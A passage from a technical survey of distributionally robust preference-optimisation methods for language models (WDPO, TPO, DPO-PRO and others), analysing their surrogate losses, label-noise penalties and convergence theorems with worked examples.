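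If the radius stays at 1 with 10,000 comparisons, the same adversary could move one comparison 100 units. In the theorem's form, this radius gives $\rho_0=\rho\sqrt n=100$, which grows with the dataset until it exceeds the constant the theorem allows. The summary of the theorem by Xu and colleagues includes the shrinking radius and the $1/n$ error but omits the limit on $\rho_0$.

A radius that falls as $1/\sqrt n$ suits sampling error, because the average of a random sample approaches the true average at the same rate. Preference shift, which WDPO is meant to handle, needs a fixed radius, so the approximation theorem does not cover the method's main purpose. A developer can still hold $\rho_o$ fixed in Algorithm 1, but the theorem then does not show that the algorithm's loss is close to the exact worst case.

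Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, obtain the same penalty without any reference to sample size. They fix a distribution, which may or may not be a training set, and differentiate the worst-case loss with respect to the radius. For a fixed policy at order 2,

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\frac{\text{exact worst case}-\text{mean loss}}{\rho}=G.$$

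Their proof follows the derivation above. Hölder's inequality gives the upper bound, and shifting every data point along its gradient attains it. They note that this shift approximates the worst distribution only to first order. The worst distribution in the running example is very different from such a shift, because it mixes one long move with one very short one.

The result also shows that the penalty depends on the choice of ball. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, Bartl and colleagues quote a first-order term proportional to the standard deviation of the loss across the comparisons in the data, whereas the Wasserstein term depends on how much the loss varies when a comparison changes.

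Bartl and colleagues also calculate how the best policy changes as the radius grows from zero, and at order 2 this change matches the one that adding $\rho G$ to the loss would produce. A small penalty therefore pushes training in the right direction, provided that ordinary training has a well-defined minimum. The running example has no such minimum because its DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

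A derivative at zero also does not determine how small the radius must be for the approximation to be accurate. In the running example, the worst-case loss initially rises at 0.036 per unit of radius, but its average rate of increase between radius 0 and 1 is 0.252.

### The gap at a fixed radius

An earlier version of the variation paper, *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017), contains bounds that hold at any radius. If the gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of movement, the exact worst case at order 2 lies within $h\rho^2$ of the surrogate. Keeping the factor of one half from Taylor's theorem narrows this to $h\rho^2/2$. At a fixed radius, adding comparisons to the dataset doesn't tighten these bounds.

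For a log-linear policy, the surrogate never exceeds the exact worst case. The DPO loss is convex in the feature difference, so it never falls below its linearisation. The moves $\delta_i=\rho\,g_i/G$ therefore raise the true loss by at least as much as they raise the linearised loss, and they stay within the budget.

The curvature of the loss limits the error in the other direction. With respect to the margin, the second derivative is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is never more than $\tfrac14$. A move of $t$ units changes the margin by at most $Lt$, so it can lift the loss above the tangent line by at most $L^2t^2/8$. The mean squared length of the moves is at most $\rho^2$, which gives

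$$0\;\le\;\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{L^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The lower limit depends on the adversary being able to move the data in a direction that increases the loss. With the bounded features that Xu and colleagues assume, a feature difference can have length 2 and point directly against the policy's weights. When $L=2$, its margin is −4 and its loss is 4.018, and no permitted move can increase that loss. At a radius of 0.1 the surrogate is 4.215, so the gap is negative. Bartl and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the data distribution put no probability on the boundary of the permitted region.

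Suppose the adversary is free to move a comparison that has a margin of 0 and a slope of 2, and the radius is 0.1. The DPO loss is 0.693 and the gradient has length 1, so the surrogate is $0.693+0.1=0.793$. The exact adversary moves the whole comparison by 0.1 units, which lowers the margin to −0.2 and raises the loss to 0.798. The gap is just under the upper limit of $4\times0.01/8=0.005$, which is less than 1% of the loss. The penalty accounts for about 95% of the increase that the adversary can cause.

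In the running example, with a margin of 4, a slope of 2 and a radius of 1, the surrogate is $0.018+0.036=0.054$, while the exact worst case is 0.270. The gap of 0.216 is well within the limit of 0.5, but the penalty accounts for only a seventh of the increase from 0.018 to 0.270. Adding the limit to the surrogate gives a guaranteed upper bound of 0.554, about twice the exact value.

Adding the next term of the local expansion closes the gap at margin 0 but not at margin 4. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives this term, which follows the gradient penalty. For a single comparison at order 2, it is half the squared radius times the curvature of the loss along the gradient. The theorem doesn't cover robust DPO on a training set, because it assumes that no single data point has positive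 probability and that the loss is strongly concave. If the term is added anyway, the surrogate at margin 0 becomes 0.798, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. At margin 4 it reaches only 0.089, because the curvature there is as small as the slope.

For a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in the features that the adversary moves, so the surrogate can overstate the worst case. Suppose the margin starts at 0 and initially falls by 2 per unit of movement, as before, but levels off at −1. No distribution can raise the average loss above $\log(1+e)\approx1.313$. At a radius of 1 the surrogate is still 1.693, so the gap is −0.380 or lower. A smoothness constant would limit the size of such an error but would not determine its sign. For a transformer, finding that constant would again require searching the whole input space.

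### Why the penalty fades on well-fitted comparisons

The two log-linear cases differ in radius as well as margin. Holding the slope at 2 and the radius at 1, with features free to take any value, isolates the effect of the margin:

| Margin | Penalty | Surrogate | Exact worst case | Gap | Gap as share of exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.964 | 5.982 | 6.002 | 0.020 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.693 | 2.127 | 0.434 | 20% |
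| 2 | 0.238 | 0.365 | 0.693 | 0.328 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.270 | 0.216 | 80% |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 99% |

The surrogate is nearly exact for comparisons that the policy gets badly wrong, because the loss there is almost a straight line. In absolute terms, the gap between the surrogate and the exact worst case is largest near a margin of 0, where the loss curves most. As the policy becomes more confident and the margin grows, the gap shrinks, but the penalty shrinks much faster. By a margin of 8, the surrogate misses nearly all of the worst-case loss.

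A rough calculation explains the different rates. Suppose the adversary moves a share of the probability by $t$ units. The budget limits this share to $\rho^2/t^2$. If the move is long enough to reverse the comparison, the loss afterwards is about $Lt-m$, so the contribution to the average loss is roughly

$$\frac{\rho^2}{t^2}\,(Lt-m).$$

The best distance is $t=2m/L$, which turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$ and contributes $\rho^2L^2/(4m)$. In the running example, this means moving a sixteenth of the probability by 4 units, which contributes 0.25, very close to the exact solution. The estimate applies when the policy is confident and the radius is smaller than $t$.

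The contribution of a distant move is inversely proportional to the margin $m$, whereas the penalty carries the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which falls exponentially. Raising the margin from 4 to 8 halves the contribution but divides the penalty by more than 50. This happens because the gradient depends only on the loss near the comparison, which is nearly flat, and misses the steep part farther away.

The fading also affects which policy the surrogate favours. In the earlier family of policies the feature difference has length 2 and the margin is always twice the slope. At a radius of 1:

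| Margin | Slope $L$ | Surrogate | Exact worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.246 | 0.313 | 0.067 |
| 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.116 | 0.246 | 0.130 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.054 | 0.270 | 0.216 |
| 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.010 | 0.378 | 0.368 |

The exact worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of 3.04. The surrogate keeps falling beyond that point, because each increase in the margin shrinks $\sigma(-m)$ by more than it raises $L$. Training on the surrogate would therefore push the margin up without limit, just as DPO would, and the gap between the surrogate and the exact loss would widen.

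A larger coefficient doesn't repair this. For this family, the derivative of the surrogate with respect to a positive margin is

$$\sigma(-m)\left[-1+\frac{\rho}{2}-\frac{\rho\,m}{2}\,\sigma(m)\right].$$

The bracket decreases as the margin grows. At a radius of 2 or less it is negative at every positive margin, so the surrogate always falls. At a larger radius the surrogate first rises and then falls towards zero. A policy that starts at the reference would stay there, and one that starts beyond the peak would move to ever larger margins. No radius makes a moderate margin optimal. Conflicting judgements in real datasets can stop the margins from growing without limit, but then at least part of the restraint comes from the ordinary loss on those conflicts.

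Conflicting judgements also keep the penalty from vanishing. Suppose that 99 comparisons in 100 have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of −4, with a slope of 2 and a radius of 1 throughout. The penalty is 0.200, more than five times its value when every margin is 4. The linearised adversary uses 97% of its budget to move the comparison with the negative margin 9.8 units. The exact adversary moves that comparison 4 units, which takes 16% of the budget, and uses nearly all the rest to reverse a few of the confident ones. The surrogate loss is 0.258, and the exact worst-case loss is 0.349.

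If the model then memorises the misfitted comparison and brings its margin to 4 with the slope unchanged, the penalty drops back to 0.036. The surrogate falls by 79%, from 0.258 to 0.054, but the exact worst case falls by only 23%, from 0.349 to 0.270. Most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from fitting the training label.

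## Two other surrogates: label flips in closed form and a search over embeddings

The gradient penalty ignores label flips and misses most of the damage from large changes to the text. Jian and Yang's method, TPO, handles label flips with an exact formula and searches for harmful changes to the prompt by gradient ascent on the prompt's embedding.

### The worst case over label flips

Flipping a comparison's label changes its margin from $m$ to $-m$, which raises the DPO loss by exactly $m$:

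$$\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m.$$

If the margin is negative, a flip lowers the loss.

Suppose an adversary can flip each label with probability at most $\rho$. It uses the full probability when the margin is positive and leaves the label alone when the margin is negative, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

Jian and Yang derive this formula from a Wasserstein ball around each label. The ball has order 1 and a flip counts as a distance of 1, so the radius is the largest share of the label's probability that the adversary can flip. The formula is exact for any policy, including a transformer, because it depends only on the margin, which DPO already computes.

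The penalty gives the margin a finite target. For a positive margin, the slope of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)+\rho$, which is zero at

$$m^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The target margin is 4.6 for $\rho=0.01$, 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$, and zero for $\rho\geq 0.5$. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust loss is 0.418 at the running example's margin of 4 and 0.325 at the target, so training would lower the margin toward the target. In a real policy, one change to the parameters moves many margins at once, so they will not all reach the target.

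### Label smoothing and corrections for noisy labels

Label smoothing gives almost the same loss as TPO's. It weights the loss on the recorded label by $1-\varepsilon$ and the loss on the reversed label by $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) call this method conservative DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. The reversed-label loss equals the recorded-label loss plus $m$, so the weighted sum is $\log(1+e^{-m})+\varepsilon m$. For positive margins, this is TPO's loss with $\rho=\varepsilon$.

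For negative margins, smoothing lowers the loss, while TPO leaves it unchanged. At a margin of −4 and a rate of 0.1, the smoothed loss is 3.618 and TPO's is 4.018. Smoothing also gives such comparisons a slightly weaker gradient, with a slope of −0.88 against −0.98. The two losses have the same minimum if the rate is below one half.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different loss, called rDPO, for training labels that random errors have flipped at a known rate. In terms of the margin it is

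$$\log(1+e^{-m})-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The correction has the opposite sign to TPO's, so it encourages larger margins. At an error rate of 0.1, it subtracts an eighth of the margin from the loss, which falls to −0.482 in the running example.

The signs differ because rDPO is designed to undo flips already in the training data, whereas TPO is designed to withstand flips that might appear after training. A developer whose labels contain random errors would get a more cautious policy from TPO, but not an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

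### Limits on each comparison and shared budgets

TPO limits the flips on each comparison separately. A Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset would limit only the average, so the adversary could spend its budget where it does the most damage. Take four comparisons and $\rho=0.25$:

| Margin | DPO loss | Added loss, limit on each comparison | Added loss, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
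| 1 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.125 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.530 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

With separate limits, the adversary flips a quarter of the probability on each of the three comparisons with positive margins and leaves the fourth comparison's allowance unused. With a shared budget, it completely flips the comparison with the largest margin, which increases the loss by nearly three times as much.

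Separate limits add $\rho$ times the average of $\max(m,0)$ over all comparisons. A shared budget adds $\rho$ times the average of $\max(m,0)$ over the fraction $\rho$ of comparisons with the largest margins. The shared budget never adds less, and the two add the same amount when all the margins are equal. Both versions would therefore have the same target if every margin could be chosen freely. The shared version is easy to compute by sorting the margins, although sorting within a small training batch only approximates sorting the whole dataset.

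The choice between a shared budget and separate limits matters most for shifts concentrated on one topic. Suppose users reverse all the labellers' judgements about advice on stress, which makes up 5% of the comparisons, and agree with the rest. A shared budget of 0.05 covers this shift, but separate limits cover it only at $\rho=1$, where the target margin is zero for every comparison.

Separate limits also weaken the protection in the original stress example, where 90% of labellers preferred the comforting response. At a radius of 0.3, the shared budget gave a best margin of 0.41. With separate limits, the adversary can flip 30% of the labels that favour the comforting response, which is only 27% of all labels, and the best margin rises to 0.53.

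Within a group, TPO also uses the same radius for every comparison, however clear or doubtful its label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that conservative DPO and rDPO similarly treat all comparisons alike, and lists newer methods that adjust the correction for each comparison. One of them, FA-DPO, predicts the probability of a label flip from features of the data, and is consistent only if that prediction model is correct.

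### What the label formula captures that the gradient misses

The label penalty grows in proportion to the margin, while the gradient penalty shrinks as the margin grows. With $\rho=0.1$ for labels, the label penalty is 0.4 at a margin of 4 and 0.8 at a margin of 8.

The label formula can also approximate the large changes to the text that the gradient penalty misses. Swapping the two responses while keeping the label reverses the feature difference, so it has the same effect on the loss as flipping the label. With the running example's feature difference and radius, the adversary can afford this for a sixteenth of the probability, which gives an average loss of

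$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{m}{16}.$$

Since the adversary can always choose this plan, the expression is a lower bound on the exact worst case. For the earlier family of policies, whose margin is twice the slope, it comes much closer than the gradient penalty at larger margins:

| Margin | DPO loss plus gradient penalty | DPO loss plus $m/16$ | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.313 |
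| 3.04 | 0.116 | 0.237 | 0.246 |
| 4.00 | 0.054 | 0.268 | 0.270 |
| 6.00 | 0.010 | 0.377 | 0.378 |

Unlike the gradient-penalty surrogate, the label formula also has a sensible minimum, at a margin of $\log 15\approx2.71$. The exact worst-case loss at that margin is 0.251, 2% above its lowest possible value.

The same lower bound holds for a transformer, because swapping the responses reverses its margin exactly. The share of probability the adversary can swap depends on the distance between a comparison and its swapped version, so the transport cost must allow the responses to change. TPO's prompt cost does not allow this. Jian and Yang instead choose the label radius by validation accuracy, from values between 0.001 and 0.2.

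### Robustness to labels alone

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that labels need protection more than any other part of the data. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so they understand this process well and can reduce their uncertainty about it by collecting more data. Human judgements stay noisy however many one collects, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Language models and reward models used in place of human labellers also make errors. Kim and colleagues add that robustness to the whole distribution lets the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, which can make training too cautious on the data the model actually encounters.

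Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label $q$, the estimated probability that people prefer the first response. The adversary can replace $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q).$$

This is a chi-squared ball. With only two possible labels, it is also a Wasserstein ball of radius $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, so DPO-PRO amounts to TPO's label penalty with a radius that depends on how divided the judges are. When the policy favours the first response by a margin $m$, the penalty is

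$$\min\left\{q,\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\right\}m.$$

With $\rho=0.1$ and a margin of 4, the penalty is 0.63 if the judges split evenly, 0.38 if 90% prefer the first response, and zero if they are unanimous. The best margin for a 90% majority falls from 2.2 under DPO to 1.4. It is zero for majorities of 65% or less, so the policy learns nothing from those comparisons.

Most preference datasets have a single yes-or-no label per comparison, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who still want robustness smooth the labels first, but every comparison then gets the same radius. Without smoothing, the method needs repeated judgements, or scores from a reward model or a language model, to differ from DPO.

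Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons, using the 3-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini. They took a reward model's preferences as the truth and mixed in reversed preferences during training. The baselines were DPO and Dr. DPO, which lets an adversary reweight the comparisons within a Kullback-Leibler ball. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred one, in per cent:

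| Share of preferences reversed | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |

The paper states that DPO-PRO beats both baselines on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but both baselines score higher on those measures at a noise level of 0.3. When GPT-4o mini judged the responses, both baselines led at 0 and 0.3, and DPO-PRO led only at 0.6. At 0.6, most of the training preferences are reversed, which favours any method that learns less from them.

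In a second test, models wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers in India. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the training data's reward functions and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Nothing in DPO-PRO's design explains why noise would nearly double its win rate, so chance may account for part of the increase.

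The argument for protecting only the labels is convincing for sampling error, but less so for preference shift, because more prompts from the same pool give no information about users who ask different questions. DPO-PRO also assumes that agreement among the judges means the label is reliable, so it offers least protection when the judges agree with each other but not with the users. In the stress example, the adversary would need $\rho\approx5.4$ to reach the users' preferences. The largest value in the experiments was 0.1, which lets the adversary lower the preference for comfort only from 90% to 81%.

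Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend label robustness to rankings of $K$ responses. The adversary can replace each recorded ranking with other rankings, with total probability at most $\rho$. There are $K!$ rankings to consider, but the worst one always lists the responses from the policy's lowest score to its highest, so sorting the scores finds it. The robust loss is

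$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. With two responses, this is exactly TPO's label formula.

Wu and colleagues define their ball by total variation distance, which is the Wasserstein distance when any two different rankings are a distance of 1 apart. Their ball is therefore a Wasserstein ball, but it doesn't account for how similar two rankings are. Suppose a policy gives four responses scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reversing the correct ranking adds 6 to the loss and swapping the bottom two responses adds 1, yet both changes have a distance of 1. A transport cost based on the number of reversed pairs would distinguish them.

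The experiments measured how well the policy's ranking of four responses matched clean rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. After training on clean data, Qwen3-8B scored 0.362 using the non-robust method and 0.347 using the robust method with radius $\rho=0.05$. When every training ranking had a lower-ranked response moved to the top, the scores fell to 0.103 and 0.146. Doubling the radius to 0.10 reduced the robust score on this corrupted data to 0.076, below the non-robust score.

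### Training at a fixed transport price

A label can only be flipped, but a prompt can change in far too many ways to list. TPO's search over prompts builds on *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017). That paper fixes the transport penalty $\lambda$ instead of prescribing a radius, so all that remains of the dual problem is the search for the worst replacement for each training example.

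Sinha and colleagues show that this remaining search is easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty for moving a data point is large enough. The penalty then curves more sharply than the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. They acknowledge that a larger penalty means less robustness.

In the running example, the loss has a curvature of at most 1 in the features, and a squared-distance penalty with weight $\lambda$ has a curvature of $2\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.5 guarantees a single peak. At 0.5 the adversary moves the comparison by only 0.039 units. The exact solution for a radius of 1 needs a $\lambda$ of 0.25, which is too low for the guarantee.

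Fixing the penalty coefficient also makes some radii unreachable. In the running example, only a coefficient of exactly 0.25 can produce a radius between 0.085 and 3.915. In a dataset with varied margins and slopes, comparisons switch to the long move at different values of the coefficient, so the total movement changes more gradually.

### TPO's search over prompt embeddings

Jian and Yang fix the price and also confine each perturbation to a ball. With the cost written as squared distance, their surrogate for the prompt shift within one group is

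$$\lambda\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\Big[\bar\ell(h_i+\delta;\theta)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of the prompt, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\bar\ell$ is the DPO loss including the label penalty. In each training iteration, the algorithm first takes $K$ steps of gradient ascent on $\delta$ for each comparison in the batch, starting from $\delta=0$ and pulling $\delta$ back to the ball whenever it leaves. It then raises the weights of groups with high losses. Finally, it updates the policy by gradient descent on the weighted loss, holding the perturbations and group weights fixed.

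The group weights must stay within a total variation distance, the group radius, of the training proportions. In the experiments on emotional text, the smallest of six groups made up 3% of the training data, so a group radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise that group's weight to 13%. This part of the worst case is simple because the adversary chooses only six weights.

In TPO's definition of a prompt shift, responses to new prompts follow the usual distribution for those prompts. The algorithm departs from this definition by keeping both responses fixed, which pairs the altered prompt with responses to the original one. Jian and Yang also acknowledge that perturbing embeddings may not capture every way real prompts vary.

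The prompt search accounts for most of the extra training time. On UltraFeedback with a 1-billion-parameter model and two H100 processors, group reweighting added about 3.5 minutes to a DPO run. The prompt search added a further 10.3 minutes, and the label penalty added 1.1.

### Why the result is not a bound

Applying the search to the running example, with the label penalty switched off and a radius of 1, separates the effect of the fixed price from that of the confinement. The exact worst-case loss is 0.270. With a perfect search, the surrogate's value depends on the price:

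| Price $\lambda$ | Perturbation unconfined | Perturbation confined to 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.100 | 0.127 |
| 0.20 | 1.203 | 0.220 |
| 0.25 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 0.50 | 0.519 | 0.519 |

Without confinement, every fixed transport penalty gives an upper bound on the exact worst case, by duality. Confinement removes this guarantee at low penalties because it rules out the long moves that increase the loss most. At high penalties the best move is short anyway, so confinement changes nothing and the value is still too high. The confined surrogate can therefore be above or below the exact worst case.

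With a perfect search, the confined surrogate bounds the worst case of an easier problem, in which the adversary can move each comparison by at most $\rho$. For the running example, that worst case is 0.127, less than half the exact value. As with the label flips, the difference comes from replacing a shared budget with a limit on each comparison. An incomplete search can only lower the surrogate's value, so even this weaker guarantee may fail in practice.

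Confinement also changes which policy training prefers. For the family whose margin is twice its slope, with a price of 0.25 and a perfect search:

| Margin | Exact worst case | Unconfined | Confined to 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.313 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| 3.04 | 0.246 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| 4.00 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 6.00 | 0.378 | 3.250 | 0.253 |

The unconfined surrogate is lowest at a margin of 4, a little above the exact optimum of 3.04. Above 4, the long move becomes worthwhile and the surrogate's value rises steeply. The confined surrogate excludes this move and keeps falling, so minimising it leads to ever larger margins, as with the gradient penalty. In TPO, only the label penalty would stop this growth.

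### What a single ascent step does

In the emotion experiments, Jian and Yang take one ascent step ($K=1$) with a step size of 0.001. The transport penalty has zero slope at $\delta=0$, so its coefficient does not affect this step. The policy update then holds $\delta$ fixed, so the subtracted penalty is constant. With a single step, the coefficient can therefore influence training only through the group weights.

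If the step stays inside the ball, the policy update is, to first order, the same as for a squared-gradient penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005, half the step size. The radius matters only if the step would leave the ball, which requires a gradient longer than 14 at the smallest radius Jian and Yang tried and 141 at the largest. They found that accuracy rose as the prompt radius increased from very small values and then quickly levelled off, as expected if the ball had stopped limiting the step.

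In the running example, such a step would move the comparison by 0.000036 units. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\rho = 1$, the surrogate's value would be 0.268, almost equal to the exact 0.270. But the term $\lambda\rho^2$ makes up 0.25 of the surrogate's value, and it does not depend on the policy, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The rest is almost exactly the DPO loss. A surrogate can therefore nearly match the exact worst-case value while training the policy almost as DPO would.

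With a label radius of 0.1, switching on the label penalty reverses the direction of the search for comparisons whose margin is above the target of 2.2, because the robust loss then increases with the margin. At a margin of 4, for example, gradient ascent moves towards a prompt that makes the policy more confident in the recorded label, and no longer towards prompts on which the policy would prefer the wrong response. This raises the loss because the label adversary has already flipped a tenth of the probability.

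## What the theorems guarantee, and for which objective

WDPO, TPO and a third method, DRO-REBEL, all have convergence theorems that limit how far the policy trained on $n$ comparisons can be from the policy that unlimited data from the same source would give. None of the theorems covers the objective that the training code minimises. For log-linear policies, though, the bound on the gap shows how much the difference between the objectives can matter.

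### WDPO's theorem

Xu and colleagues analyse the exact worst-case loss over a ball of distributions. This loss is $W(\theta)$ when the ball is centred on the true data distribution and $W_n(\theta)$ when it is centred on the $n$ training comparisons. Their Theorem 1 bounds the distance between the respective minimisers, $\theta^W$ and $\theta_n^W$.

The theorem assumes a log-linear policy whose feature vectors have length at most 1 and whose parameter vectors have length at most $B$. It also assumes coverage. For every distribution $Q$ in the ball and every direction $u$ of length 1, the feature difference $v$ must satisfy

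$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(u\cdot v)^2\big]\ge\kappa>0.$$

If the feature differences had no component along some direction, the data would give no information about the parameters in that direction. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\theta_n^W-\theta^W\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{\ell_{\max}}{\gamma\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The length limits keep every margin between $-4\beta B$ and $4\beta B$. The largest possible loss is therefore $\ell_{\max}=\log(1+e^{4\beta B})$, and the curvature constant is $\gamma=\beta^2\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B)$.

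The proof uses the dual form of the robust objective. For a fixed dual multiplier, this form contains an average, over the comparisons, of terms between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between this average and its expectation, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, $W_n(\theta)$ and $W(\theta)$ differ by at most $\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

The next step shows that $W$ is strongly convex, which means that it rises at least as fast as a parabola in every direction from its minimum. For any $Q$ in the ball, the expected loss has curvature of at least $\gamma\kappa$ in $\theta$, and taking the maximum over $Q$ preserves this. Hence

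$$W(\theta)\ge W(\theta^W)+\frac{\gamma\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^W\rVert^2.$$

Because $\theta_n^W$ minimises $W_n$, the value of $W$ at $\theta_n^W$ exceeds the minimum of $W$ by at most twice the Hoeffding error. The parabola then bounds the distance from $\theta_n^W$ to the minimiser of $W$ by a multiple of the square root of this excess. The Hoeffding error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the bound on the distance shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving their bound takes only four times as many.

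With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$, $\kappa=0.1$ and 95% confidence, $\ell_{\max}$ is 0.913 and $\gamma$ is 0.0024, so the bound on the squared distance is about $20{,}600/\sqrt n$. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 4, which takes about 26.6 million comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons, the size of UltraFeedback, the theorem limits the distance to 9.2.

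Part of this reflects a real difficulty. These constants keep every margin within 0.4 of zero, so the policy gives every label a probability between 40% and 60%, and each comparison carries little information about the parameters. A larger $B$ allows larger margins but lowers the curvature. The threshold is 9.5 million at $B=10$, the smallest value that can fit the running example when $\beta=0.1$, and 6.6 billion at $B=20$.

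Xu and colleagues describe the analysis as "algorithm-agnostic", meaning that it applies to any solver that can optimise the robust DPO loss. Their own Algorithm 1 minimises the surrogate instead, and the approximation theorem behind the surrogate doesn't cover the fixed radius needed to handle preference shift.

They also remark that the analysis extends to neural policies with suitable smoothness, but smoothness alone is not enough. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the policy, so the minimiser is generally not unique and the parameters have no single point to converge to.

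### Coverage across the whole ball

Coverage is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the adversary can weaken it. Suppose the order is 2 and the transport cost uses Euclidean distance between feature differences. Let $\kappa_0$ be the coverage constant of the true distribution alone. The adversary's cheapest way to reduce coverage is to shrink every feature difference along the worst-covered direction by the same proportion. This lowers the root mean square component from $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ to $\sqrt{\kappa_0}-\rho$, so the best constant for the whole ball is

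$$\kappa=\big(\sqrt{\kappa_0}-\rho\big)^2.$$

If the radius reaches $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, coverage fails and the theorem no longer applies.

The number of features also limits the coverage constant. Feature differences have length at most 2, so their mean squared length is at most 4. This total is spread over $d$ directions, so $\kappa_0\le4/d$. A coverage constant of 0.1 therefore requires 40 features or fewer. With 4,096 features, the radius must be below 0.031. Even at a radius close to zero, the theorem would need about 280 billion comparisons to be informative, with the other constants unchanged.

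### The uniformity objection

The proof also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy chosen without looking at the data, but Xu and colleagues prove their loss bound for a fixed $\theta$ and then apply it at $\theta_n^W$, which depends on the training comparisons. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, object to this step.

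A bound that is reliable for a policy fixed in advance can fail for $\theta_n^W$, because $\theta_n^W$ is chosen for having the lowest worst-case loss on this sample. Similarly, a fair coin flipped ten times has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads every time, but among 1,000 such coins, the chance that at least one does is 62%.

The optimal transport price also depends on the sample, so a bound proved for a fixed price does not automatically apply to it. Xu and colleagues argue that their bound holds for all prices at once because $\ell_{\max}$ is the same at every price, but a shared upper limit on the loss does not imply this.

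Sahu and Wells repair the argument by covering the set of parameters and dual multipliers with a finite grid. They prove the bound at all grid points simultaneously, then extend it to the rest of the set because the loss changes little between neighbouring points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which adds a term of about $d\log n$ to $\log(2/\delta)$ under the square root.

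They make this repair for their own loss, but it also works for WDPO, because the DPO loss changes by at most $2\beta$ per unit of parameter movement and the optimal dual multiplier never exceeds $\ell_{\max}/\rho^p$. The rate remains $n^{-1/4}$ apart from logarithms, but the bound gets weaker. With 20 features, the threshold rises from 26.6 million to about 3.2 billion if the other constants stay the same. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO becomes informative at 1.6 million.

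Sahu and Wells add that the original bound only appears to be independent of $d$, because the coverage constant usually shrinks as features are added. The limit of $4/d$ is an example of this.

### A faster rate for DRO-REBEL

DRO-REBEL is Sahu and Wells's robust version of REBEL, a training method that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to each prompt and a reward function scores them. The new policy then minimises

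$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

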